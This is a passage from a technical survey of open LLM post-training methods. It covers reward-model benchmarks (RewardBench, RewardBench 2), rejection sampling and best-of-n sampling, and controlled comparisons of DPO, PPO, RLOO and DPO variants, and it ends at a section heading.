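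Another disagreement is over which models count as open. Arena complained that the paper reported open models as receiving less than 9 percent of the data, when the true figure was 40.9 percent. The paper's figure covers only fully open models. Adding its 29.7 percent for open-weight models gives 38.6 percent, close to Arena's number. The narrower category is the relevant one for open recipes. Lambert, Morrison and colleagues noted in November 2024 that none of the top 50 models on Arena's site had released its post-training data.

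Arena kept private testing. Under its April 2026 rules, set out in *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), any developer may test several variants before release, as capacity allows. The score stays "preliminary" until enough people have voted on the public model, and Arena removes models that companies listed before release if the released version is different.

### RewardBench and the public reward models

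Reward model scores determine what counts as better during training, but before 2024 there was no common test for reward models. Developers mostly checked them on held-out parts of existing preference datasets, where disagreement between annotators limits accuracy to between 60 and 70 percent. In March 2024, a team led by Ai2 released *RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024), which tests reward models on pairs of responses where it is clearer which one is better.

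RewardBench's main test set has 2,985 preference pairs in four categories. A reward model passes an item if it scores the chosen answer higher than the rejected one, so random guessing gives 50 percent. Chat has 358 pairs with an obvious difference in quality. Chat Hard has 456 pairs, many with a rejected answer that looks polished but responds to a slightly different prompt. Safety has 740 pairs, which test whether the model prefers refusals to dangerous requests and answers to harmless requests that contain alarming words. Reasoning has 1,431 pairs that set correct code or mathematics against versions with errors. A fifth part reuses older preference data and counts half as much as each of the others.

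More than 80 models took part, and the table shows six of the top 20.

| Model | How it scores an answer | Overall | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Older data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM 8B | Reward model | 89.0 | 96.9 | 76.8 | 92.2 | 97.3 | 74.3 |
| Eurus-RM 7B | Reward model | 81.6 | 98.0 | 65.6 | 81.2 | 86.3 | 71.7 |
| Starling-RM 34B | Reward model | 81.4 | 96.9 | 57.2 | 88.2 | 88.5 | 71.4 |
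| Tülu 2 DPO 70B | Implied reward | 76.1 | 97.5 | 60.5 | 83.9 | 74.1 | 52.8 |
| Llama 3 70B Instruct | Prompted as a judge | 75.4 | 97.6 | 58.9 | 69.2 | 78.5 | 70.4 |
| Zephyr 7B (early version) | Implied reward | 73.4 | 91.6 | 62.5 | 74.3 | 75.1 | 53.5 |

DPO models such as Tülu 2 and Zephyr could be scored as reward models because any DPO model implies a reward function. This implied reward did not transfer well to the older preference data, where the two DPO models did little better than guessing while the dedicated reward models got more than 70 percent right. Nearly every model in the top 20 scored above 90 on Chat, so that category hardly affected the ranking. ArmoRM, built on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, led mainly because of its scores on Chat Hard and Reasoning.

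### Does a better reward model score produce a better model?

Ivison and colleagues tested this within months. They trained four reward models, two with 13 billion parameters and two with 70 billion, either on UltraFeedback alone or on a larger mix of datasets. They used each one to train the same 13-billion-parameter Tülu 2 model with PPO. They also tried a simpler method that needed no further training, sampling 16 answers per prompt and keeping the highest-scoring one.

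| Reward model | RewardBench | Average with best of 16 | GSM8K after PPO | Average on all tests after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13B, UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 56.9 | 53.0 | 62.2 |
| 13B, mix | 79.8 | 58.3 | 51.0 | 61.6 |
| 70B, UltraFeedback | 73.6 | 61.1 | 58.0 | 62.8 |
| 70B, mix | 73.9 | 60.6 | 51.5 | 61.8 |

The reward model with the highest RewardBench score produced the worst trained model, and the one with the lowest score produced the second best. But the trained models differ by only 1.2 points, and some of that may be noise. The safest reading is that an 18.8-point difference on RewardBench had no visible effect on the trained models' scores. Choosing the best of 16 answers identified the most useful reward model but ranked the others badly.

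*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) went further and reported a negative correlation between RewardBench scores and training results among top reward models. The paper introduced a competing benchmark, but Ai2, which built RewardBench and had no reason to make it look bad, got results that point the same way.

Two differences may explain the mismatch. RewardBench tests reward models on answers that other models and people wrote earlier, while PPO needs a reward model that can judge the policy's own answers, which change as the policy learns to raise its score. Accuracy also measures only which answer scored higher, whereas PPO uses the size of the difference too, so a reward model can rank every pair correctly and still push the policy hard towards something trivial.

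### What RewardBench 2 changed

Ai2 addressed some of these weaknesses in *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025). A reward model now has to pick the one correct answer out of four, which lowers the score from random guessing to 25 percent. About 70 percent of the 1,865 prompts are unpublished questions from real chatbot users, so they don't overlap with the benchmarks that developers use to test finished models. New categories cover factual errors and following precise instructions, such as answering without the letter "u".

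Another new category, Ties, tests the size of score differences with questions that have several correct answers, such as naming a color of the rainbow. A good reward model should score every correct answer above every wrong one, with a larger gap between the two groups than among the correct answers. If "red" scored far above "green", PPO would teach the policy to always say "red".

Leading models scored about 20 points lower than on the first version. The best reward model in the study, Skywork-Reward-V2 with 8 billion parameters, scored 84.1 percent overall but only 66.3 on following precise instructions. Gemini 2.5 Pro, prompted as a judge, scored lower overall (79.5) but much higher on mathematics (89.8 versus Skywork's 77.6).

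Malik and colleagues found that scores on the new benchmark closely track how well a reward model picks the best of several answers, but are less closely linked to results with PPO. Those results can get much worse if the reward model and the policy come from different model families, so they warn against simply taking the top model from the leaderboard. The right choice depends on the model being trained. Researchers still use the benchmark to compare judges, as *Beyond Rubrics* did in June 2026.

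### Tülu 3 separates development from testing

Scores on every benchmark in this section are also less reliable because developers try many data mixtures and settings, keep whatever raises the scores, and then report those same scores as their result. For Tülu 3, Ai2 used a development suite of tests to guide its decisions and an unseen suite whose scores the team did not look at until the models were finished.

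| Skill | Development suite | Unseen suite |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | MMLU, PopQA, TruthfulQA | MMLU-Pro, GPQA |
| Reasoning | BigBenchHard, DROP | AGIEval English |
| Mathematics | MATH, GSM8K | DeepMind Mathematics |
| Coding | HumanEval, HumanEval+ | BigCodeBench |
| Instruction following and chat | IFEval, AlpacaEval 2 | IFEval-OOD, HREF |
| Safety | Average of six tests | None |

Keeping some tests unseen during development matters a great deal for this recipe because its final training stage uses data aimed at GSM8K, MATH and IFEval. A high score on those three could mean only that the model had learned their format. Ai2 wrote IFEval-OOD for the unseen suite to check whether a model can follow kinds of instructions not in IFEval. The unseen suite has no safety tests, so any overfitting to the six safety tests used during development would go unnoticed.

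The larger suite also reduced the influence of AI judges on the average score. AlpacaEval was one of six tests in the first Tülu study and one of 12 in the main Tülu 3 comparison.

The TruthfulQA questions in UltraFeedback had shown that benchmark questions needed to be removed from training data. Ai2 removed them from its own data and published its tool for doing so. RewardBench 2 later used this tool to check its prompts against 20 common benchmarks. Ai2 also released its evaluation code, OLMES, with recommended settings for each test. Small choices in such code can change a score considerably, and they vary even within the Tülu 3 report. It lists 15 solved examples per PopQA question for the two smaller models and three for the largest, so readers can't directly compare the largest model's PopQA score with the others. Because the code is public, they can at least rerun the models with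 the same settings.

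## How did rejection sampling spread, and what role does it play?

Rejection sampling lets a developer use a reward model without running reinforcement learning. Meta relied on it for Llama 2 Chat, but open recipes used it much less than DPO. Lambert describes it in his book as one of the "most widely used yet least documented" methods in preference fine-tuning.

### The algorithm

One round has four steps:

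1. Choose a set of prompts and draw $n$ answers to each from the current model.
2. Score every answer, usually with a reward model.
3. Keep the highest-scoring answer to each prompt and discard the others.
4. Fine-tune the model on the kept answers with the ordinary SFT loss, then start again from the new model.

The name comes from statistics, where people use rejection sampling when they can't draw from a distribution directly. They draw from a simpler one and throw away the draws that fail a test.

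Developers can vary the third step by pooling all the answers and keeping the highest-scoring ones overall. In an example from Lambert's book with five prompts and four answers to each, this keeps two answers to the third prompt and none to the fifth, whose best answer scores only 0.6. Pooling tends to drop the prompts that the model handles worst. According to Interconnects, Apple kept the best answer to every prompt so that no prompt would disappear from the training data.

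Best-of-n sampling stops after the third step. It shows the user the highest-scoring answer and leaves the model unchanged, so the model must generate $n$ answers for every request. Rejection sampling generates the extra answers only during training, but the fine-tuned model only approximates what best-of-n would have produced. Some papers use "rejection sampling" for both methods.

### How far best-of-n can drift

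Choosing answers by score changes which answers appear, so best-of-n drifts from the original model, as RLHF does. To calculate the drift, let $u$ be the share of the model's output that scores below a given answer. For one random answer, $u$ is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. For the best of $n$ answers, high values are more common, and the probability density is $nu^{n-1}$. This is also how many times more likely the answer is under best-of-n than under the original model. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of that ratio:

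$$\int_0^1 nu^{n-1}\log\left(nu^{n-1}\right)du=\log n-\frac{n-1}{n}$$

The result, in nats (the unit of KL divergence when the logarithm is natural), is 0.64 for 4 answers, 1.84 for 16 and 3.17 for 64. Since $e^{1.84}$ is about 6.3, best-of-16 typically makes the answers it gives about six times as likely, and it can't make any answer more than 16 times as likely.

Many papers treated this formula as exact. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that it is only an upper bound. The calculation above assumes that the model almost never gives the same answer twice. Suppose instead that it gives one of two answers, each half the time. Best-of-16 nearly always returns the better one, but that only doubles its probability, so the divergence is $\log 2$, or 0.69 nats, instead of 1.84. The bound is nearly exact for long, varied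 answers and loose for yes-or-no questions.

Reinforcement learning can make a model drift much further than best-of-n can. *RLHF Workflow* (Dong, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) points out that in Anthropic's RLHF training the average ratio between the new and old probabilities exceeded $e^{25}$. Best-of-n can't multiply any probability by more than $n$, so it would need over 70 billion answers per prompt to match this. A small drift suggests that the model has kept its other abilities, but the quality of the selected answers depends on the scorer.

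The bound also covers only one round. If fine-tuning copied best-of-16 perfectly, the second round would pick the best of 16 answers that were each already the best of 16, which is equivalent to the best of 256. Five such rounds would be equivalent to the best of about a million, and the bound would rise to 12.9 nats.

### From WebGPT to Llama 2

OpenAI's WebGPT, from December 2021, was a version of GPT-3 that searched the web and answered questions with references. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned it on about 6,000 human demonstrations and trained a reward model on about 16,000 human comparisons. They used the reward model either to pick the best of 64 answers from the fine-tuned model or to train that model further with PPO. Compared with a single answer from the fine-tuned model, people preferred the best of 64 answers 68 percent of the time and the PPO-trained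 model's answer 58 percent of the time. Combining the two methods added little.

The comparison favors best-of-64, which uses far more computing power per question. Nakano and colleagues also note that 64 attempts let the model visit more websites, and that they trained their reward model mostly on answers from fine-tuned and best-of-n models, which may have made it easier for PPO to exploit. PPO also needed tuning.

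The 68 percent figure also shows how imperfect the scorer was. Beirami and colleagues show that, by the scorer's own ranking, the best of $n$ answers can beat a single answer at most $n/(n+1)$ of the time. For 64 answers that limit is 98 percent, and the actual rate should be close to it when the answers are varied. People agreed with the scorer's choice much less often.

Meta trained Llama 2 Chat, released in July 2023, on the selected answers, a step not taken with WebGPT, and repeated the process. Its annotators made more than 1.4 million comparisons, delivered in weekly batches. As these came in, Meta trained better reward models and a new version of the chat model, then had annotators compare that version's answers. Without these new comparisons, the reward models would soon have been scoring answers unlike any in their training data.

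Meta trained separate reward models for helpfulness and safety because the two goals can conflict. The safety model predicted annotators' choices 64.5 percent of the time on Meta's safety comparisons but only 56.2 percent of the time on its helpfulness comparisons, where the helpfulness model was right 63.2 percent of the time. Guessing would score 50 percent. When Meta later ran PPO, it used the safety score for prompts it had tagged as risky and for any answer with a safety score below 0.15. Otherwise it used the helpfulness score.

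Llama 2 Chat went through five versions. Meta used only rejection sampling up to the fourth, then added PPO. The third version trained only on answers from the second and became worse at writing rhyming poems. Meta fixed this by including the best answers from all earlier versions in the training data. Only the 70-billion-parameter model generated answers for rejection sampling. The smaller models trained on its output, so for them the method was closer to imitating a stronger model.

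### Public versions of the method

Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2023) published the same loop in *RAFT* three months before Llama 2 and tested it on public data. They fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on the chosen answers in HH-RLHF and trained a 3-billion-parameter reward model on the dataset's preference pairs. In each round, they drew up to 32 answers to each of 2,048 prompts and fine-tuned on the best ones. They also trained the same starting model with PPO. The table shows the reward model's average score for answers to 4,608 test prompts.

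| Training | Average reward |
|---|---|
| SFT only | 0.77 |
| PPO, KL penalty 0.1 | 2.08 |
| PPO, KL penalty 0.05 | 2.16 |
| RAFT, 8 answers per prompt | 2.14 |
| RAFT, 32 answers per prompt | 2.29 |

Seven people then compared answers to 100 prompts without knowing which model had produced them. RAFT with 32 answers beat the first PPO model 66 to 14, with 20 ties, and beat the PPO model with the higher reward 44 to 32.

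RAFT had an advantage in this test because PPO's four networks did not fit in memory with full training, so the team trained PPO with LoRA while RAFT updated the whole model. This weakens the evidence that RAFT is the better algorithm, but it also shows RAFT's practical appeal. RAFT generates, scores and trains in separate steps, so it needs only one model in memory at a time. On eight A40 chips, it took about seven hours with 32 answers per prompt, compared with 8.7 hours for the fastest PPO run. In separate runs, generating more answers helped only slightly, with each doubling from 8 to 32 adding less than 0.1 to the reward.

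Other groups published related methods in 2023. Dong and colleagues explain that RRHF, which appeared at about the same time as RAFT, took its candidate answers from many sources, whereas RAFT mostly used the model's own. ReST fine-tuned the model several times on one batch of samples, raising the minimum score each time. *BRiTE* (2025) links ReST and similar methods to expectation maximization, an older statistical procedure that alternates between estimating something unobserved (here, the model's reasoning) and refitting the model to that estimate.

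Statistical rejection sampling is closer to the original statistical technique. It accepts an answer with probability $e^{(r-r_{\max})/\beta}$, where $r$ is the answer's reward and $r_{\max}$ the highest reward available. With $\beta = 0.1$, an answer that scores 0.1 below the best has a 37 percent chance of acceptance. The accepted answers follow the optimal policy $\pi^{*}$ that the DPO derivation starts from. Developers can turn them into preference pairs and train on those with a loss like DPO's.

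*RLHF Workflow*, published by Dong and colleagues in May 2024, describes the RLHFlow project, which also combined sampling with DPO. The team first fine-tuned the base version of Llama 3 8B on public instruction data. It then trained a reward model on public preference datasets to stand in for human annotators. In each of three rounds, the current model answered 20,000 new prompts several times (the paper gives both 8 and 16 answers per prompt). The best and worst answers to each prompt became a preference pair, so the training also used answers that rejection sampling would have discarded.

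| Model based on Llama 3 8B | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled (percent won) | MT-Bench | GSM8K | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHFlow, SFT | 10.2 | 7.69 | 74.2 | 65.2 |
| RLHFlow, DPO on existing pairs | 22.5 | 8.17 | 79.8 | 63.4 |
| RLHFlow, three rounds of fresh pairs | 31.3 | 8.46 | 80.7 | 64.6 |
| Meta's own chat version | 22.9 | 8.16 | 79.6 | 61.6 |

Fresh pairs clearly raised chat scores, but mathematics and coding scores rose only about a point over ordinary DPO. The team could raise the AlpacaEval score to 44.8, but academic test scores then fell sharply, so it chose a less extreme model after people had looked at some of its answers.

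RLHFlow published its data and code, but its reward model started from Meta's chat version of Llama 3, the only version available when the project began. Meta had already trained that model on its own private human preference data, so the experiment doesn't show how well the pipeline would have worked with a reward model built entirely from public ingredients.

### Why open recipes used it less

Companies made repeated sampling and training routine. In 2024, Lambert counted five rounds of preference training for Llama 2, six for Llama 3.1 and four for NVIDIA's Nemotron, and wrote on Interconnects that such approaches were "largely not reproduced in the open community". The cost of human labels explains some of the difference. Lambert estimated from the Llama 2 figures and rumors that Meta had spent at least $10 million to $20 million on preference data for a final model. Open groups could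 hardly afford a new batch for every version, and reusing old batches was risky. On a small paid contract, Lambert's team at Hugging Face tried to apply preferences collected for one model to another, and the attempt failed.

A team that uses a public reward model doesn't have to pay for labelling, but it still has to generate the answers. DPO on UltraFeedback requires no generation, whereas three RLHFlow rounds with 16 answers per prompt require 960,000 answers. Tülu 3's SFT data has almost a million examples, so generating 16 answers to each prompt would produce about 15 million answers per round.

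Lambert and colleagues tried rejection sampling for Tülu 3 anyway and reported it among the methods that did not work. They drew several new answers to each SFT prompt, added the original answer, and had a reward model or an AI judge pick the best. The rejected answers could supply preference pairs. They planned to rerun the whole post-training pipeline on the new data until scores stopped improving, but they found the gains "minimal for the amount of compute required" and left the method out of the final recipe. They published no scores for these runs, so outsiders can't tell how small the gains were or how thoroughly the team searched for better settings.

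The team found that publicly available judges often had trouble identifying the best candidate, which may help explain what went wrong. Results were also much better when the original answer stayed among the candidates, which suggests that it was often better than anything the new model wrote. Open groups could get strong original answers cheaply from proprietary models, as they had since Alpaca. A lab that already has one of the strongest models has no better model to copy, so it gains more from selecting among its own model's answers. This may explain the difference between company and open practice just as well as cost does, though nobody has tested this directly.

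Tülu 3 also had poor results with an online version of DPO, in which the current model writes two answers and a reward model picks the better one. On mathematics problems, this brought little or no improvement on GSM8K and lowered the score on MATH. RLHFlow succeeded with a similar idea, but its gains over ordinary DPO were mostly in chat.

Lambert's book comes with code that tests whether the reward model is helping, using little computing power. It trains one model on the highest-scoring answers to GSM8K problems and another on randomly chosen answers. If the first is no better than the second, the reward model isn't providing useful information, and generating more answers for it to score would waste computing power.

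### Filtering with a reliable scorer

A program can check answers to mathematics problems with known solutions, which largely removes the need for a judge. *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* (Xiong, Yao and colleagues, 2025) used such problems to compare rejection sampling with reinforcement learning. The rejection sampling method, RAFT, trains only on correct answers. The reinforcement learning method, GRPO (group relative policy optimization), scores each answer against the others drawn for the same prompt. With both methods, the model attempted 1,024 problems in each round and gave four answers to each. The table shows average accuracy on three mathematics benchmarks, with 16 attempts at each question.

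| Training | Qwen2.5-Math 7B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 23.6 | 13.1 |
| Iterative DPO | 48.8 | not reported |
| RAFT | 52.3 | 25.9 |
| PPO | 52.5 | 26.9 |
| RAFT++ | 56.1 | 27.6 |
| GRPO | 56.3 | 28.4 |

Plain filtering nearly matched PPO on the Qwen model but finished four points behind GRPO. RAFT++ nearly tied with GRPO, but it is more than simple filtering because it borrows two parts of PPO. It corrects for changes in the model while it trains on a batch, and it limits how much a token's probability can change.

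The experiments also suggest that filtering does so well because it skips problems for which every sampled answer is wrong. If all four answers to a problem are wrong, RAFT keeps none of them and GRPO scores them all zero because none beats the average, so neither method learns from the problem. Reinforce, a basic reinforcement learning algorithm that does not skip such problems, improved markedly when Xiong and colleagues removed them from its training.

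Wrong answers still have some value when the model only sometimes solves a problem. RAFT++ learned faster than GRPO at first, but its answers quickly became less varied. After about 100 rounds its progress slowed, and GRPO overtook it. A model that keeps repeating one successful approach has fewer chances to discover a better one. On the Llama model, the team preserved more variety by loosening the limit on how much a token's probability could increase, and RAFT++ then did better late in training.

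These results cover two fairly small models and one subject. Hanze Dong and Wei Xiong were also lead contributors to RAFT and RLHFlow, so much of the public evidence for the method comes from the same researchers. Still, the contrast with Tülu 3 fits the view that the scorer was a large part of the problem there. DeepSeek also used a filtering stage, alongside reinforcement learning, to train its reasoning model R1.

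## Was DPO the better method or the cheaper one?

Rejection sampling and PPO require generating new answers. DPO can use a ready-made dataset instead, but the model then never gets feedback on its own mistakes. In controlled comparisons, methods that train on new answers usually produced somewhat better models. DPO therefore probably became popular more for its low cost than for its results.

### PPO and DPO on the same data

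In 2024, Ivison and colleagues compared DPO and PPO directly. They took five preference datasets, cut the larger ones to 60,908 pairs, and trained the same 13-billion-parameter Tülu 2 model on each dataset, once with DPO and once with PPO. They trained PPO's reward models on the same pairs. The last four columns show PPO's lead over DPO in points.

| Dataset | DPO average | PPO average | Reasoning | Coding | Truthfulness | Safety |
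|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stack Exchange | 56.7 | 57.3 | 0.0 | +4.0 | −2.0 | +0.6 |
| Chatbot Arena 2023 | 54.7 | 55.9 | −1.0 | +0.5 | −2.7 | +12.1 |
| HH-RLHF | 57.8 | 57.9 | +1.0 | +1.7 | −2.0 | −0.6 |
| Nectar | 58.4 | 58.7 | +5.4 | +6.6 | −8.0 | −0.7 |
| UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 62.2 | +1.1 | +1.8 | +2.2 | −0.1 |
| Mean | 57.7 | 58.4 | +1.3 | +2.9 | −2.5 | +2.3 |

PPO had a higher average than DPO on all five datasets. Its mean lead of 0.7 points is small but statistically significant. Some category leads depend on a single dataset. The safety lead disappears without the Arena votes, and the reasoning lead shrinks to 0.3 points without Nectar. Coding is the only category in which PPO beat DPO on every dataset. Ivison and colleagues noticed that PPO models were far more likely to write out their steps when solving a problem, which may explain the gains in reasoning.

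The choice of preference data mattered more than the choice of algorithm. With DPO, switching from Arena votes to UltraFeedback raised the average by 6.3 points, and switching from Nectar, the second-best dataset, to UltraFeedback raised it by 2.6.

PPO does give developers more ways to improve a model, because it can use a larger reward model and unlabeled prompts. With a 70-billion-parameter reward model and prompts from the GSM8K training set, the 13-billion-parameter model's GSM8K score rose from 46 to 62. But PPO can also lower a model's scores. When the team used a reward model of the same size and a mixture of prompts with extra mathematics and code to train a model based on Llama 3 8B, the model's average score fell from 61.3 to 58.9, while DPO had raised it to 64.1.

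### Other tests of PPO

Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, asked why ChatGPT and Claude relied on PPO when DPO models led academic benchmarks. They suspected that academic PPO runs used poor settings. In their first attempt, with batches of 64, PPO cut a 34-billion-parameter model's score on introductory programming problems from 38.6 to 18.0 percent. They raised the score to 44.4 percent by normalizing the advantages (how far each result beats the value model's estimate), using much larger batches, and letting the reference model slowly follow the policy.

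With these settings, GPT-4 preferred PPO's answers to DPO's on HH-RLHF prompts in 42 percent of comparisons and DPO's in 30 percent, with the rest tied. On CodeContest, a set of competitive programming problems, PPO raised the share of solved problems from 15.2 to 22.4 percent, while DPO lowered it to zero. The DPO model wrote meaningless snippets of code, so its score looks more like the result of a failed run than a fair measure of the method. PPO's advantage also depended on model size. On the introductory problems, a 7-billion-parameter model scored 30.0 percent after SFT alone and 29.4 percent after PPO.

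Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) at Cohere, an AI company, got the opposite ranking in *Back to Basics*. They compared several methods by having GPT-4 judge each model's answers against reference answers. The table shows the percentage of comparisons each model won.

| Method | Reddit summaries, Pythia 6.9B | HH-RLHF, Pythia 6.9B | HH-RLHF, Llama 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO, 4 answers per prompt | 77.9 | 43.7 | 64.1 |
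| RAFT, 4 answers per prompt | 73.2 | 42.1 | 63.3 |
| REINFORCE | 70.7 | 37.9 | 55.3 |
| DPO | 66.6 | 39.0 | 61.9 |
| PPO | 67.6 | 29.2 | 32.0 |

DPO easily beat PPO on both HH-RLHF tests. But the Llama model trained with PPO gave answers averaging only about 17 tokens, compared with 104 for DPO, so this PPO run probably had problems.

Ahmadian and colleagues mainly wanted to show that language models don't need PPO's machinery. A pretrained model starts out so capable that destructive updates are rare, and PPO's limit on changes took effect less than 5 percent of the time in their runs. They went back to the much older REINFORCE algorithm and to a version of it called REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO). RLOO draws $k$ answers to a prompt and compares each answer's reward $R_i$ with the average of the others:

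$$A_i = R_i-\frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j\neq i}R_j$$

If four answers earn rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 6, each answer's advantage is its reward minus the mean reward of the other three. The best answer's advantage is $6-2=4$, so training makes it more likely. The worst answer's is $1-3.67=-2.67$, so training makes it less likely. Using this mean as the baseline removes the need for a value model, which leaves three networks in memory instead of four.

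These studies differ on whether PPO or DPO performs better, but in each, at least one method that trains on newly generated answers beat DPO. RLOO's lead over DPO ranged from 11.3 points on summaries to 2.2 on HH-RLHF with the Llama model.

### Why fixed pairs limit DPO

The DPO loss for a pair depends only on the probabilities of its two answers, so it can miss a shift toward other answers. Xu and colleagues illustrate this with a model that has three possible answers, A, B and C. The reference model gives A and B half the time each and never gives C, and the only preference pair ranks A above B. The DPO loss reaches its minimum as soon as B's probability is zero, even if most of the probability moves to C. A policy that gives A 10 percent of the time and C 90 percent of the time has the same loss as one that always gives A. PPO could not learn to give C, because its KL penalty would be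 infinite for any policy that does.

The example is extreme, because real language models give every answer some probability, and it violates a condition in the original DPO proof. But Xu and colleagues saw a related problem when they trained a model on pairs from SafeRLHF, a dataset with separate labels for safety and helpfulness. Their starting model had learned from Alpaca's data, whose answers are quite different from SafeRLHF's. After DPO, only 55.4 percent of its answers were safe. Fine-tuning it on SafeRLHF's safe answers before DPO raised this to 71.8 percent. Four rounds of DPO on the model's own answers, labelled by a reward model, raised it to 99.9 percent. PPO reached 99.5 percent and gave more helpful answers.

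Google DeepMind's *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (2024) also found a clear advantage for online methods, which generate answers during training. The researchers tested whether the offline data covered too few kinds of answer or was of poor quality, but neither explained the gap by itself. Models trained offline were better than those trained online at picking the better of two answers, but worse at writing good ones. That is plausible for DPO, since its loss rewards a model for ranking pairs correctly.

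Online DPO keeps DPO's loss but builds its preference pairs from the current model's own answers. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a study done at Meta, tested how recent those answers need to be. The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on math problems, with a program checking the answers, and separately on ordinary chat requests, with a public reward model scoring the responses.

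| Training | MATH-500 (percent correct) | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled (percent won) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 47.4 | 27.3 |
| DPO, all answers generated before training | 53.7 | 53.2 |
| DPO, new answers from a model updated every 100 steps | 58.9 | not reported |
| DPO, updated every 10 steps | 57.2 | 81.6 |
| DPO, updated every step | 58.7 | 83.1 |
| GRPO, updated every step | 58.1 | 75.2 |

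Offline DPO probably fell behind because its pairs went out of date as the model changed. The starting model had written the answers in those pairs, so the gap did not come from using another model's answers. On mathematics, updating the answer-writing model every 100 steps was enough to close the gap. The trained model had probably also learned some of the judge's tastes, because its AlpacaEval scores are very high for its size.

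Meta's scorer was more reliable than the reward model that judged solutions in Ai2's runs for Tülu 3, which may explain why online DPO worked better on mathematics in Meta's runs.

Online DPO loses much of DPO's compute savings because it needs a scorer and a steady supply of new answers. Lanchantin and colleagues used at least eight H200 chips just to generate those answers. Periodic updates recover some of the savings, because many machines can generate a large batch of answers independently.

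Public reward models have since made online training easier for open groups. *Rufus-Air*, an open recipe from September 2026, ends with online RLHF. This stage uses only the prompts from Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, not the original answers or human labels. The model generates its own answers, and a public Skywork reward model scores them.

### What IPO, KTO, ORPO and SimPO change

Many researchers kept DPO's fixed pairs but changed its loss. Four of the best-known variants fit on one line each with some shorthand. Let $\Delta_c$ be the log-ratio $\log\big(\pi_\theta(y_c\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_c\mid x)\big)$ for the chosen answer, and $\Delta_r$ the same for the rejected one. Let $\ell_c$ and $\ell_r$ be the average log-probability per token of each answer, and let $o(\ell)=\log\frac{e^{\ell}}{1-e^{\ell}}$ be the corresponding log-odds.

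| Method | Loss | Difference from DPO |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | $-\log\sigma\big(\beta(\Delta_c-\Delta_r)\big)$ | |
| IPO (identity preference optimization) | $\big(\Delta_c-\Delta_r-\tfrac{1}{2\beta}\big)^2$ | Aims for a fixed margin |
| KTO (Kahneman–Tversky optimization) | $\lambda_c\big[1-\sigma(\beta(\Delta_c-z))\big]$ for a good answer, $\lambda_r\big[1-\sigma(\beta(z-\Delta_r))\big]$ for a bad one | Needs no pairs |
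| ORPO (odds ratio preference optimization) | $-\ell_c-\lambda\log\sigma\big(o(\ell_c)-o(\ell_r)\big)$ | Adds an SFT term and drops the reference model |
| SimPO (simple preference optimization) | $-\log\sigma\big(\beta(\ell_c-\ell_r)-\gamma\big)$ | Averages over length, sets a target margin and drops the reference model |

IPO addresses overfitting. If the data always ranks one answer above another, DPO can keep lowering its loss by widening the margin without limit. With $\beta=0.1$, DPO's loss falls from 0.47 at a margin of 5 to 0.007 at a margin of 50. IPO's loss rises from zero to 2,025 over the same range, so training narrows the margin if it exceeds 5.

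KTO learns from single answers marked good or bad, such as chatbot replies that users rate thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Its loss includes an estimate of how far the policy has moved from the reference model, and it weights good and bad examples separately. The method draws on prospect theory, in which people feel a loss more sharply than a gain of the same size (*Insights into Alignment*, 2024).

ORPO and SimPO save memory because they need no reference model. SimPO's $\gamma$ requires the chosen answer to lead by a minimum amount.

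### Which gains survived equal tuning

A new method can look better just because its inventors tuned it more carefully than the baseline. *PORT* (2024) tuned each method separately on mathematics problems, using pairs whose rejected solutions had altered digits. DPO reached 58.9 percent on GSM8K, ahead of IPO (56.4), ORPO (55.4) and KTO (54.6).

In *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025) tried at least six values of $\beta$ and four learning rates for each method in each main test. After tuning, the other methods did about as well as DPO or worse. ORPO improved when they gave it a separate SFT stage and a $\beta$ parameter, which made it more like DPO. The remaining differences depended mainly on whether a loss compares the two answers in a pair, as DPO, IPO, SimPO and ORPO do, or scores each answer separately.

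In the largest comparison, *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, Li (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model with DPO and 19 variants, five times each, and tested the results on GSM8K. None of the variants beat DPO by a statistically significant margin, but ORPO averaged 4.1 points higher and missed significance only under a strict correction for the 19 comparisons. With just five runs per method, the experiment could easily have missed a modest improvement.

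SimPO was the only variant that differed significantly from DPO, scoring 11.5 points lower. The gap probably reflects the settings more than the method, because Li used $\beta=0.1$ throughout. DPO multiplies $\beta$ by a total over all tokens, while SimPO multiplies it by a per-token average, so the same value has a much weaker effect in SimPO. With Li's $\gamma$ of 0.5, the chosen answer's average log-probability per token would have to be 5 higher than the rejected answer's to reach the target margin, so its tokens would typically have to be about 150 times as likely. In a separate test with a 7-billion-parameter model, SimPO came first with 85.8 percent, ahead of DPO's 83.9.

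Kruzhilov finds a similar problem within DPO, where $\beta$ changes both the size of each update and the strength of the preference. The paper's formulas imply that, at the start of training with $\beta=0.1$, IPO's loss is 200 times as steep as DPO's with respect to the margin. Common optimizers rescale updates, which offsets much of this difference, but it is another reason to tune each method separately.

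Some advantages over DPO did hold up. In *A Practical Analysis of Human Alignment with \*PO* (2024), DPO, SimPO and a length-normalized DPO were within 0.05 points of each other at their best settings, but the other two did better than DPO across the rest of the settings. That helps a group that can try only a few settings. According to the survey *Fine-tuning Large Language Models with Limited Data* (2024), KTO beats DPO when labels are noisy or when good and bad examples are imbalanced. KTO can also use data that DPO can't.

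### Did cheap experiments steer research toward new losses?

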